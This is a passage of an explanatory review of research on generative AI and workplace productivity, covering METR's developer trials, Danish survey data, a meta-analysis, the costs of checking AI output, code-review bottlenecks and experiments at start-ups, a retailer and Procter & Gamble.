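A "task" in these trials is a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it goes into the software. Cui and Demirer's team argue that company habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object to such counts because AI may lead developers to split the same work into more pieces. Their own trial at METR therefore defined each task before deciding whether the developer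 could use AI on it.

The 16 developers in that trial had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of the 246 tasks. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. They reported how long each task took and recorded their screens so the researchers could check the reported times.

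On average, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Much of this work was verification. The developers also complained that the AI did not use their unwritten knowledge of the project, and they lost the most time on the tasks they knew best.

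It is less clear why they felt faster. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for quicker work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way. None of them could observe how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it, and neither can workers who answer surveys about the time AI saves them, including a large Danish survey.

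### The follow-up, and the tasks developers held back

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, after developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write and test code with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

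METR thinks both estimates are probably too low. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

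Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back from the study three of the tasks that AI would halve, the researchers see only seven tasks and measure a saving of 14%.

Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to define. Developers often did unrelated work while an agent was running, and then could not say how many minutes the task had taken. Some abandoned tasks when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

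*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, looked for tasks and developers with larger time savings than the overall figure of about 6%. AI reduced the time spent by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. The developer who benefited most saved 25%. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help more, though it saved far less time than they expected.

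Outside the trial, people report much bigger effects. METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that it had multiplied the value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the gap between how fast people feel they work and their measured speed.

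Part of the gap may exist because value is not the same as speed. Someone who uses AI to build a small program that would otherwise not have been worth writing has gained something, although no existing task became faster. But the survey still depends on each person's guess about a year without AI, and the trial shows that such guesses can be poor even for a single hour. A manager whose staff say AI has doubled their output should therefore measure that output.

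METR is now considering shorter and better-paid trials, as well as trials with a fixed list of tasks so that participants can't hold any back. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) registers a plan for a trial with a fixed list. On a single day at a company's offices in India, programmers do two blocks of seven set tasks with different levels of AI. The same models also attempt every task alone, to show what the programmers add. However, set tasks are seldom as complicated as the ones people bring from their own projects.

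### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Period and AI | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2020–21, assistant built on GPT | 5,172 support agents | 15% more problems resolved per hour |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–23, Copilot autocomplete | 4,867 developers in companies | 26% more tasks per week |
| Noy and Zhang | Early 2023, GPT-3.5 | 453 professionals writing short texts | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
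| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 2023, GPT-4 | 758 consultants | 25% faster and 40% better on suitable tasks; 19 percentage points fewer right answers on the unsuitable one |
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | 16 developers on projects they knew well | 19% more time |
| METR | From August 2025, coding agents | 57 developers | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |

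Experience explains much of the spread. A general-purpose answer helps someone who doesn't have a better one, but anyone who does gains little from it and still has to read and correct it. This fits the results for the support agents, the writers and the open-source developers, who knew their own code about as well as anyone could. It also means that the METR developers might have gained from the same tools in a project they had never seen. Becker and colleagues did not test this, but they note that their results are consistent with it.

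The type of task matters for a related reason. A press release or a simple web server can be written from the instructions alone, but a change to a ten-year-old program must fit decisions that nobody recorded, and reviewers will reject it if it lacks documentation or tests. Becker and colleagues found that an agent could often write the core of such a change but still leave out the documentation or tests. Nearly all of these trials tested people working alone, while an experiment at Procter & Gamble also included teams.

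The METR data give little support to the common criticism that inexperience slowed the developers. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Skill with AI may still matter elsewhere, because knowing how to use a code editor is different from knowing how to question a model and check its output.

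Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to measure that second skill. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to teach themselves how language models work, for at least three hours a day over three days. A randomly chosen half could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other students could use anything except AI. The ChatGPT group scored 0.56 out of 1 on the final exam and the others 0.48. Skill at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers predicted who gained most from AI, but grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not.

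Among beginners with ChatGPT, an outline of the topics to study raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.45, though the evidence was weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. This suggests firms might get more from a short guide than from telling staff to spend longer with the tool. But the trial measured what students learned rather than work they produced, and 20 people dropped out of the group without AI, compared with nine from the group with it, so the two groups who sat the exam may have differed. It is also unclear how Anand and Idan measured skill, which they list among the students' self-assessments but later describe as inferred from behaviour.

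Who gets the tool and who takes part can distort a trial's result in either direction. Managers at the support company gave the assistant to agents who were already better than average, which exaggerated the gain until the economists corrected for it. The keenest AI users stayed out of METR's trial, which hid part of the gain.

### What the average of 45 studies is worth

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 45 studies. Its preferred estimate is that generative AI raises productivity on a task by about 17%. Based on the studies' abstracts, 31 found gains, 12 had mixed results and two found no effect. Of the 26 studies that reported who benefited most, 16 found that it was less skilled or less experienced people.

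The 17% average is uncertain because researchers are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies can usually detect only effects that look large. If imprecise studies report bigger gains than precise ones, some disappointing results are probably missing. Coupé and Wu found signs of this and tried two corrections. One assumes the distortion grows in proportion to a study's margin of error and lowers the average to 7.4%. The other assumes it grows with the square of that margin and leaves the average at 16.7%. Standard practice is to use the second if the first finds an effect above zero, as it did here, but 7% to 17% is a reasonable range.

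Gains averaged about 22% in quantity and about 8% in quality, although the difference could be due to chance. Experiments showed a stronger statistical association between AI and productivity than studies that relied on natural events, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, but the percentage gains did not clearly differ.

These figures apply to single tasks, not whole jobs. In the claims office, where staff spend a third of their time on letters, a 17% gain in letter-writing would let them settle about 5% more claims. The average also doesn't predict the gain in any one office, because almost all the variation between studies reflects real differences in tasks, people and tools.

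### Results that newer models have probably overtaken

The 19% slowdown no longer describes what AI does for experienced programmers. METR believes that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than in early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, through three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which Cui and Demirer had tested at Microsoft and Accenture, raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The developers chose their own tools, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. The gains in finished software were also much smaller. Even so, the 26% gain from the Copilot trials is out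 of date as a measure of what coding tools can do.

The consultants' business case is probably out of date as a test too. GPT-4 failed to check a spreadsheet against interview notes in 2023, but much of current agents' work involves several files. The finding that people accept a plausible wrong answer is likely to last longer, because the errors that remain in better models are harder to spot.

Noy and Zhang's result may now understate the saving on short, generic texts. They warned that GPT-3.5 could not look up facts or use a company's own information, and current systems can do both when the firm gives them access. Coupé and Wu's average also mostly describes older tools, because it draws on studies published by early 2025.

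In customer support, AI has helped novices but not experts, and the later experiment at Alibaba has so far shown the same pattern. That may weaken as models come to outperform the best agents. The 2020 assistant could offer experts little because it had learned from experts, but experts could learn from a model that solves problems they cannot. It would then be more useful to compare a person using AI with the AI alone, as the trial in India did. Noy and Zhang's graders had already scored the two about equally in 2023.

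## Following saved time through to a firm's output

Suppose an employee works a 40-hour week and uses AI for 8 of those hours. The tool cuts the time that work takes by 30%, which saves 2.4 hours. Checking and correcting the output takes 0.8 hours, leaving 1.6. If the employee spends half of that on extra work, the firm gains 0.8 hours' worth of output, or about 2% of the 40-hour week.

All these inputs are assumptions, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most. The gain would be 3% if checking took no time, and 4% if the employee either turned all the remaining time into output or used AI for twice as many hours. Most of the trials timed the whole task, so their results already include the participant's own checking, and a firm that starts from one of them risks deducting that time twice. These results don't include checking done by other people.

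### How far one faster step can speed up the whole

Even with no losses along the way, speeding up part of a job has a limited effect. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by at most

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The denominator is the new total time as a fraction of the old. It adds the part that did not change, 1 − p, to the part that did, p ÷ s. If a fifth of the work goes twice as fast, the new time is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the old, so output per hour can rise by 11%. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who wrote a 1967 paper on the limits of computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which presents a framework for human effort in AI-assisted work, cites it.

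| Share of work AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| 30% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 257% | 400% |

Doubling the speed of half the work raises output more than making a fifth of it instant. In the 40-hour week above, the largest possible gain was about 6%, but checking and unused time reduced the actual gain to 2%.

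In software, the share can be small. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), writing and testing code takes up roughly 25 to 35% of the work. The rest is review, working out what users need, debugging, meetings and documentation. A tool that wrote and tested code instantly, and did nothing else, could therefore raise output by a third to a half.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested models of different strengths on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that each year of AI progress cut the time per task by 8%. Ten such years would cut it by 57%. If AI were still used for only a fifth of the work, output would rise by 13% over the decade. Larger gains would depend on using AI for more of the work.

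### Time saved in 11 Danish occupations

The best evidence on time saved in ordinary jobs comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to help, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They ran the survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, each time getting about 25,000 complete responses from about 7,000 workplaces. They could also link the responses to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

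Chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours on average, whereas trials in some of the same occupations had often found gains above 15%. Part of the difference arises because trials have concentrated on the jobs where chatbots help most. In a revised version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), the average is 3.0%, but marketing staff saved 6.1%, software developers 5.6% and teachers 0.7%.

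Most of the rest comes from the small share of the week people spent using the tools, which is p in the formula. The typical user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and on those days actively used it for 5 to 6% of working time. The true figure may be below 3%, because people estimated their own savings, and the programmers in METR's trial made estimates that were far too high.

To find out whether the savings affected pay or hours, the economists compared changes in both for users and similar non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and other users 4% more. But both groups had already earned more before chatbots arrived, and the gaps did not widen afterwards. The first version of the study ruled out average effects above 1% up to June 2024, and the revised version, with records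 up to December 2024, rules out effects above 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day saw no detectable change. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged use did not change either.

By the end of 2024, however, users had increased their hours in a new occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, and those who switched tended to move to better-paid work.

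These results don't cover output, because the firms' accounts available to the economists ended in 2022. If a clerk settles more cases in the same hours for the same salary, the employer gains but the clerk's pay record doesn't change. In the first version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7% of users' productivity gains reached their pay. The data also end before coding agents became common, so the results cover offices using chatbots, not the tools of late 2026.

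Users reported benefits 10 to 40% larger where the employer encouraged use. In the revised version, 41% of people had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily where the employer did nothing to promote it. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Employers chose their own policies, and those that encouraged AI may have had staff with more to gain from it. But firms that encouraged use looked much like those that did not, since age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. Users reported smaller gains where employers offered training or a company chatbot without encouraging use, perhaps because those schemes were mainly meant to prevent misuse.

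### What checking costs, and who pays for it

Checking AI output takes little effort when a glance or an automatic test is enough, but much more when the checker must redo the reasoning. The checking also often falls to someone other than the person who saved the time.

Suppose a claims handler takes 6 minutes to check an AI-written letter and catches every error. One letter in ten contains an error, and each error that goes out takes the appeals team two hours to resolve. Skipping the check saves the handler 6 minutes a letter but adds an average of 12 minutes to the appeals team's work, so the office should check every letter. A handler with a target to meet still has a reason to skip the check, because the extra work falls on the appeals team.

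A better model does not necessarily solve this. If it makes an error in only one letter in forty, skipping the check adds an average of 3 minutes a letter to the appeals team's work, which is less time than the check takes. The office now saves time by not checking, but one in forty letters sent to customers is wrong, where none were before. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly concludes from a formal model that workers can rationally hand work to AI without checking it enough, and that a more capable AI need not improve quality because it may change how much they check.

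Errors that slip through can delay other work too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and wait for someone's attention. If the team works at a fixed rate, the average wait is

λq ÷ (2 × (1 − λm))

where λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, m is the average time per task in hours, and q is the average of the squared times. Because q squares the times, a few very long tasks can raise it a great deal.

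Suppose one claim arrives every two hours on average and takes exactly an hour by hand. Then m and q are both 1, and a claim waits half an hour before anyone starts on it. With AI, each claim needs only half an hour of review, but one in twenty later needs six more hours of repair. The average time per claim falls from 60 minutes to 48, so the office's labour productivity does not fall, but q rises to 2.35 and the customer's wait nearly doubles, to 59 minutes.

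The result reverses when the team is busy. If nine claims arrive every ten hours, the average wait is 4.5 hours by hand and 3.8 hours with AI, because a nearly overloaded team benefits more from any cut in average time. For a team that already has more work than it can handle, Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI clears the backlog only if review plus expected repair takes less time than doing the task by hand, however fast the first draft is, and if enough of the work goes through AI. They also find that it is rational for a busy reviewer to check less, since time spent on one draft delays the others. Their model is not based on data, and the size of any delay depends on how often errors escape and how long repairs take, which few firms record.

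### Poor work passed to colleagues

Some of the checking falls to people who did not use the AI. In September 2025 BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated content that looks like good work but does little to advance the task (Fortune, 2025). BetterUp sells a staff-development platform, and the web page that presents the findings also promotes it.

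BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. About 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to sort out. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) adds that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality content.

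BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to $22 million a year. The two figures are consistent only if $186 is the cost for each person who received workslop, in which case the average across all staff is about $75 a month. At $45 an hour, that is 1 hour 40 minutes a month, or 1% of working time.

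A 1% loss would still matter when Danish users reported savings of 3%, though the two surveys covered different people. According to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, the researchers calculated the cost from respondents' estimates of their salaries and lost time. People may remember the worst cases most clearly. A fair estimate would also subtract the cost of the poor work that colleagues passed on before AI, since AI has presumably replaced some of it.

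Further evidence, beyond the vendor's survey, comes from *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), in which 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the recipient. They complained of having to verify claims, cut through padding, or redo work that they could have given to an AI themselves. One objected to documents that arrived with a request to check them for accuracy, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". Such incidents also made people warier of the sender's later work, which adds checking even when that work is sound. The percentage does not measure how much time respondents lost.

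### Where the saved hours go

In the Danish survey, 85% of the people who saved time said they put it into other job tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10% reported extra breaks or leisure. Respondents could give more than one answer. Some may have been reluctant to admit to leisure, even though the survey did not come from their employer. Some workers also hide the saved time from managers, for instance because they fear higher targets.

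Still, if most saved time goes back into work, leisure is unlikely to explain most of the missing output. The value of those other tasks matters more. A handler who spends the spare half hour on another claim raises output, but one who spends it on a longer report that nobody needs does not, though both would truthfully give the same survey answer.

Some of the saved time goes to work that AI created. About 12% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools reported extra work because of them. About 8% of users without such encouragement took on entirely new tasks, compared with roughly 17% where employers promoted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the new AI-related tasks and found that 42% involved producing content, ideas or analysis, 35% involved reviewing AI output or ensuring that its use followed the rules, and 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. Some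 of the work of fitting the tools in is the complementary investment behind the productivity J-curve and may raise output later, but reviewing will continue for as long as the tool needs it.

AI also creates work for some people who don't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly spotting and responding to pupils' use of it. A school that measured only its chatbot users would miss this extra work.

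### Approvals and later steps that do not speed up

When one step in a process gets faster, work piles up at the next one. This is clearest in software development, because companies record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer got merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than an average one.

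Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attributed about a 1.5-fold increase to AI use. Even this figure is uncertain because developers chose how much to use the tools. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. However, these figures don't measure how much the code changes are worth to customers.

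Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less detailed, with the share of changes that received a written comment from a person falling from about 39% to 21%.

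The bottleneck did not stop the extra code at this company, because the company reduced the human attention given to each change. At other companies the bottleneck seems to have remained. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes individuals coding faster while their organisations did not measurably improve in how often they released software, how long changes took to reach users, or how often releases failed.

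### Whether checking will cap the gains for good

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to verify work, not intelligence, now limits growth. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Firms can therefore produce more and more work that they cannot afford to check. Fewer people may also be able to check it, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that AI takes over.

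In their view, using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and each of two checkers catches 90% of them. Ten errors remain if both checkers miss the same ones, compared with one on average if their misses are unrelated.

Reviewers' experience gives this some support. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. People who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and developers with the heaviest loads may be more likely to use AI. The tools did take over some of the work, and 71% of those asked said their own reviewing had shifted towards larger matters such as design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. But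 56% also said they now spent more effort verifying that a change addressed the right problem, which is hard to test automatically.

One argument against a permanent cap is that AI can take on more of the checking. At the company He and colleagues studied, the rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat as automated review spread. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the rate counts only faults that someone noticed. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

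Agents can now also finish software tasks that take a person about a week. If a test suite can check the result in minutes, a longer task saves more work for each minute of checking. If a person has to read the whole result, checking time grows with the length of the task, and the gain from longer tasks is much smaller.

How far automated checking can go depends on whether it fully replaces human checking for some items or leaves a little human work on every item. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models the first situation. In its example, software can handle 20% of the checking, and staff have time for half of the rest, so 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of output gets checked. If output doubles and staff numbers do not, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If software could handle 80% of the checking, the same doubling would leave 85% of output checked. When software fully checks some items,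 the total amount of checked work grows with output, so staff time does not limit it.

In the second situation, output per hour does have a limit. If a report takes ten hours to write by hand and a person must spend an hour checking it whatever the AI does, output per hour can never rise more than tenfold. If the check takes five minutes, the limit is 120-fold. Even a permanent limit like these would be far above the 2 or 3% gains that firms see now. Checking is a constraint in 2026, but gains so far have been small mostly because AI is used in few working hours and little of the saved time becomes output.

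Part of the constraint is also the firm's choice. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, an open-source software project, and OWASP, a security organisation, require a person to review every change. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code at all. A firm that requires a person to sign off on every item limits its own output, and it can raise that limit by requiring sign-off only where a mistake would be expensive or hard to detect.

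## Finding where AI is useful and reorganising the work

A firm has to decide what to give the AI before it can decide what a person must check, and the first decision is harder. A claims office could use AI to write letters, read photographs of damage, answer the phone at night or pick out suspicious claims, but nobody knows in advance which of these would raise the office's output. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) measured how much this mapping problem holds firms back.

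Finding where AI is useful can be treated as a search, and most firms search only close to their existing work. Staff ask AI to speed up tasks they already do, such as writing emails and summarising meetings. They rarely find improvements that require changing several steps at once. In a claims office, for example, AI could summarise the evidence and draft the letter as soon as a file arrives, and the supervisor could then read only the doubtful files. That would change the jobs of the handler, the supervisor and the post room, so a handler could not try it alone.

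### A tool, a new process or a new product

Giving staff a tool is the cheapest option. A firm can start this week and stop by cancelling the licences. Failure is hard to spot because people say they save time while the firm's output stays the same. *Who will solve the AI productivity puzzle* describes a six-month randomised trial by Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, who gave 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Time spent on email fell, but time in meetings did not. A worker can answer email faster without anyone's help, but cutting a meeting requires the cooperation of everyone who attends.

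Redesigning a process can remove the slow step instead of speeding up the steps around it. This costs more, and it causes backlogs and lowers output early on, while people learn the new arrangement. Productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern called the productivity J-curve, so a good redesign can look as bad as a poor one at first.

A firm can also build AI into what it sells. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes Ranger, a start-up that began by testing other companies' software by hand. The founder learned which steps were routine and then automated them, so serving each new customer took less labour. A firm can tell fairly quickly from its sales whether this works. But customers see the mistakes, and a bad answer may lead to a refund or a lawsuit.

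### What 515 start-ups did with the same tools

Kim, Kim and Koning ran their experiment in an accelerator, a programme that trains founders and introduces them to investors. The 515 start-ups had a median team of four. Each received about $25,000 in credits for AI models and other software, and a three-hour technical class each week. In addition, 255 randomly chosen start-ups spent an hour a week on case studies of firms that had rebuilt their work around AI. The other 260 spent that hour on standard lessons for founders, such as how to define a target customer.

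The case studies compare work before and after AI. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, a new feature used to pass from a product manager to a designer, an engineer and a tester. With AI, one product manager could release features continuously, but somebody also had to write tests of whether the AI's versions improved the product. Ryz Labs used several AI coding tools to build the same idea in three ways at once, then revised the best version during a call with users. FazeShift automated the collection of customers' payments, an eight-step process in which clerks had copied data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. Its AI runs the whole process and passes only unusual cases to a person.

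Firms that saw these cases reported an average of 8.8 uses of AI, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts, and the extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. The firms that saw the cases also completed 12% more tasks, and the whole increase was in internal work such as building the product. They were 11 percentage points more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the control group.

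The count of uses is less reliable than it looks. Founders reported their own uses, and those who had just heard about AI for an hour may have noticed and reported more of what they do with it, even though two reviewers removed duplicates and invalid entries. In *The Mapping Problem*, a set of critical reading notes, thinkingaides points out that one accepted use was drafting an application to an accelerator, which has little to do with running the business.

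### What "1.9 times the revenue" means

The ratio means that the treated group as a whole had 90% more revenue, not that a typical firm nearly doubled its sales. The gains were largest among firms at or above the 90th percentile of revenue. thinkingaides notes that about the same share of firms had any revenue, 48.1% in the control group and 46.6% in the treated group. This doesn't fit easily with the finding on paying customers.

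An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose each group has 100 firms. In the control group, 52 earn nothing, 38 earn $1,000 and ten earn $5,000, for a total of $88,000. In the treated group, 53 earn nothing, 37 earn $1,000 and ten earn $13,000, for a total of $167,000. The treated group earns 1.9 times as much, but the median firm in both groups earns nothing.

For a founder, the result is therefore best read as a better chance of a large success. The result is also imprecise, because the top tenth of each real group contains only about 25 firms. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a start-up whose revenue went from nothing to $40,000 within the ten-week programme. When most firms earn little, a few like that can raise the average a lot.

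Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, also estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This is the same result in another form, since the treated firms had 2.7 more uses and 1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses, but they may also have made founders more ambitious.

*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the researchers' registered plan, listed the number of AI uses, an index of the firm's progress and survival after six months as the main outcomes, and revenue as a secondary one. The finding on uses therefore deserves more confidence than the finding on revenue. The researchers also planned to cap extreme financial figures, so it matters how much of the 1.9 remains after capping.

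The treated firms also sought 39.5% less outside capital, about $220,000 less per firm, while their demand for labour did not change. The capital figure is based on what founders expected to need, so it doesn't show that they managed with less. After eight or ten weeks of success stories, the founders may have come to believe that AI would reduce their need for investors.

thinkingaides's most serious objection is that the experiment counted tasks without measuring their quality. Some founders replaced a part-time designer with AI, or had an AI agent plan clinical trials. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, which the paper itself uses, explains why this matters. In a chain of eight steps that each go right 99% of the time, the whole chain goes right 92% of the time. If AI does one step faster but gets it right only 90% of the time, the chain's rate falls to 84%.

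### Would it work in a large, old firm?

The gains did not depend on whether the founders had technical training or on how far along the firm was before the programme. The control firms apparently did not know where to look for uses of AI. Large firms often don't know either, and they have more processes to search.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Revenue can double in ten weeks when it starts close to zero. A founder with three colleagues can change everyone's job in an afternoon, and usually knows all the work it affects. In a company of 10,000, that knowledge is spread among thousands of employees, who may have reasons to keep it to themselves. *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (Rinehart, 2026) collects business surveys in which managers blamed slow adoption on poor and scattered data, separate computer systems and the difficulty of measuring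 results. Among American factories, older plants lost the most when they adopted AI.

Case studies would probably help an established firm find more uses for AI, but the firm would need much longer to turn those uses into output. However, it has enough customers to test each use separately.

### Seven workflows at an online retailer

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised tests at a large cross-border online retailer. In each test, run between September 2023 and June 2024, the company added generative AI to one process for a random share of customers (or of products, in one test) and kept prices and the rest of the process unchanged.

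| Workflow | What the control group had | Change in sales with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Notice that no service was available | +16.3% | +5% to +28% |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | +0.1% to +5.7% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, often missing | +2.1% | +0.5% to +3.8% |
| Marketing messages to phones | About 2,000 human-written messages | +1.6% | −5% to +8% |
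| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | −12% to +3% |
| Contesting chargebacks (reversed card payments) | Outsourced staff, mostly using templates | Not measured; success rate up 15% | – |
| Translating live chats | English-speaking agents without translation | Not measured; satisfaction up 5.2% | – |

The ranges are based on the published standard errors, and the ranges for the marketing messages and the advertisement titles include zero. Only about 40% of the customers in the AI group for marketing messages received AI-written ones, which probably made any measured effect smaller. The last two results come from the retailer's own analysts and have no margins of error.

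The 16.3% figure is so large partly because the alternative was no service at all. In further trials, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. A chatbot that passed difficult questions to people raised spending by 11.5% compared with people alone, though the evidence was weaker. For a firm whose staff already answer every question, around 11.5% or lower is a better planning figure.

The other gains also came where work had gone undone. Nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no written description, and sellers left more than half of chargebacks unanswered. Managers looking for uses of AI might therefore start with work they would like done but cannot afford to staff. In the claims office, that might be answering calls after six o'clock or writing letters in the claimant's own language.

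Advertisements with AI titles got fewer views and clicks than those with sellers' titles. The model had not been trained on advertising, and its titles left out words that shoppers search for. Because the retailer kept some sellers' titles for comparison, it could see the difference in 12 days. If it had changed every title at once, it might have attributed the drop to a slow January.

Sales rose because more visitors bought something, while the average order stayed about the same size. Customers did not return more goods or leave worse ratings, which suggests that the AI was not leading them to make bad purchases. Fang and colleagues estimate the gain from four of the workflows at about $5 per customer per year.

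That $5 is before subtracting the cost of building and running the AI, so it measures extra sales rather than profit or total factor productivity. Two of the researchers were consultants to the retailer and a third worked there. Managers had chosen the seven workflows because they looked promising, so an average process would probably gain less. The retailer seems to have found the exercise worthwhile, since it had more than 40 uses of generative AI by 2024 and over 60 by 2025.

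### One person with AI, or a team of two

Testing AI inside an existing process doesn't show whether the process still needs the same people. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develops new products with both technical staff from research and development and commercial staff, who tend to think about products differently. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 of these professionals spent a day on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one technical and one commercial person, with or without generative AI. Several independent judges rated their proposals.

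Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it, using half the labour.

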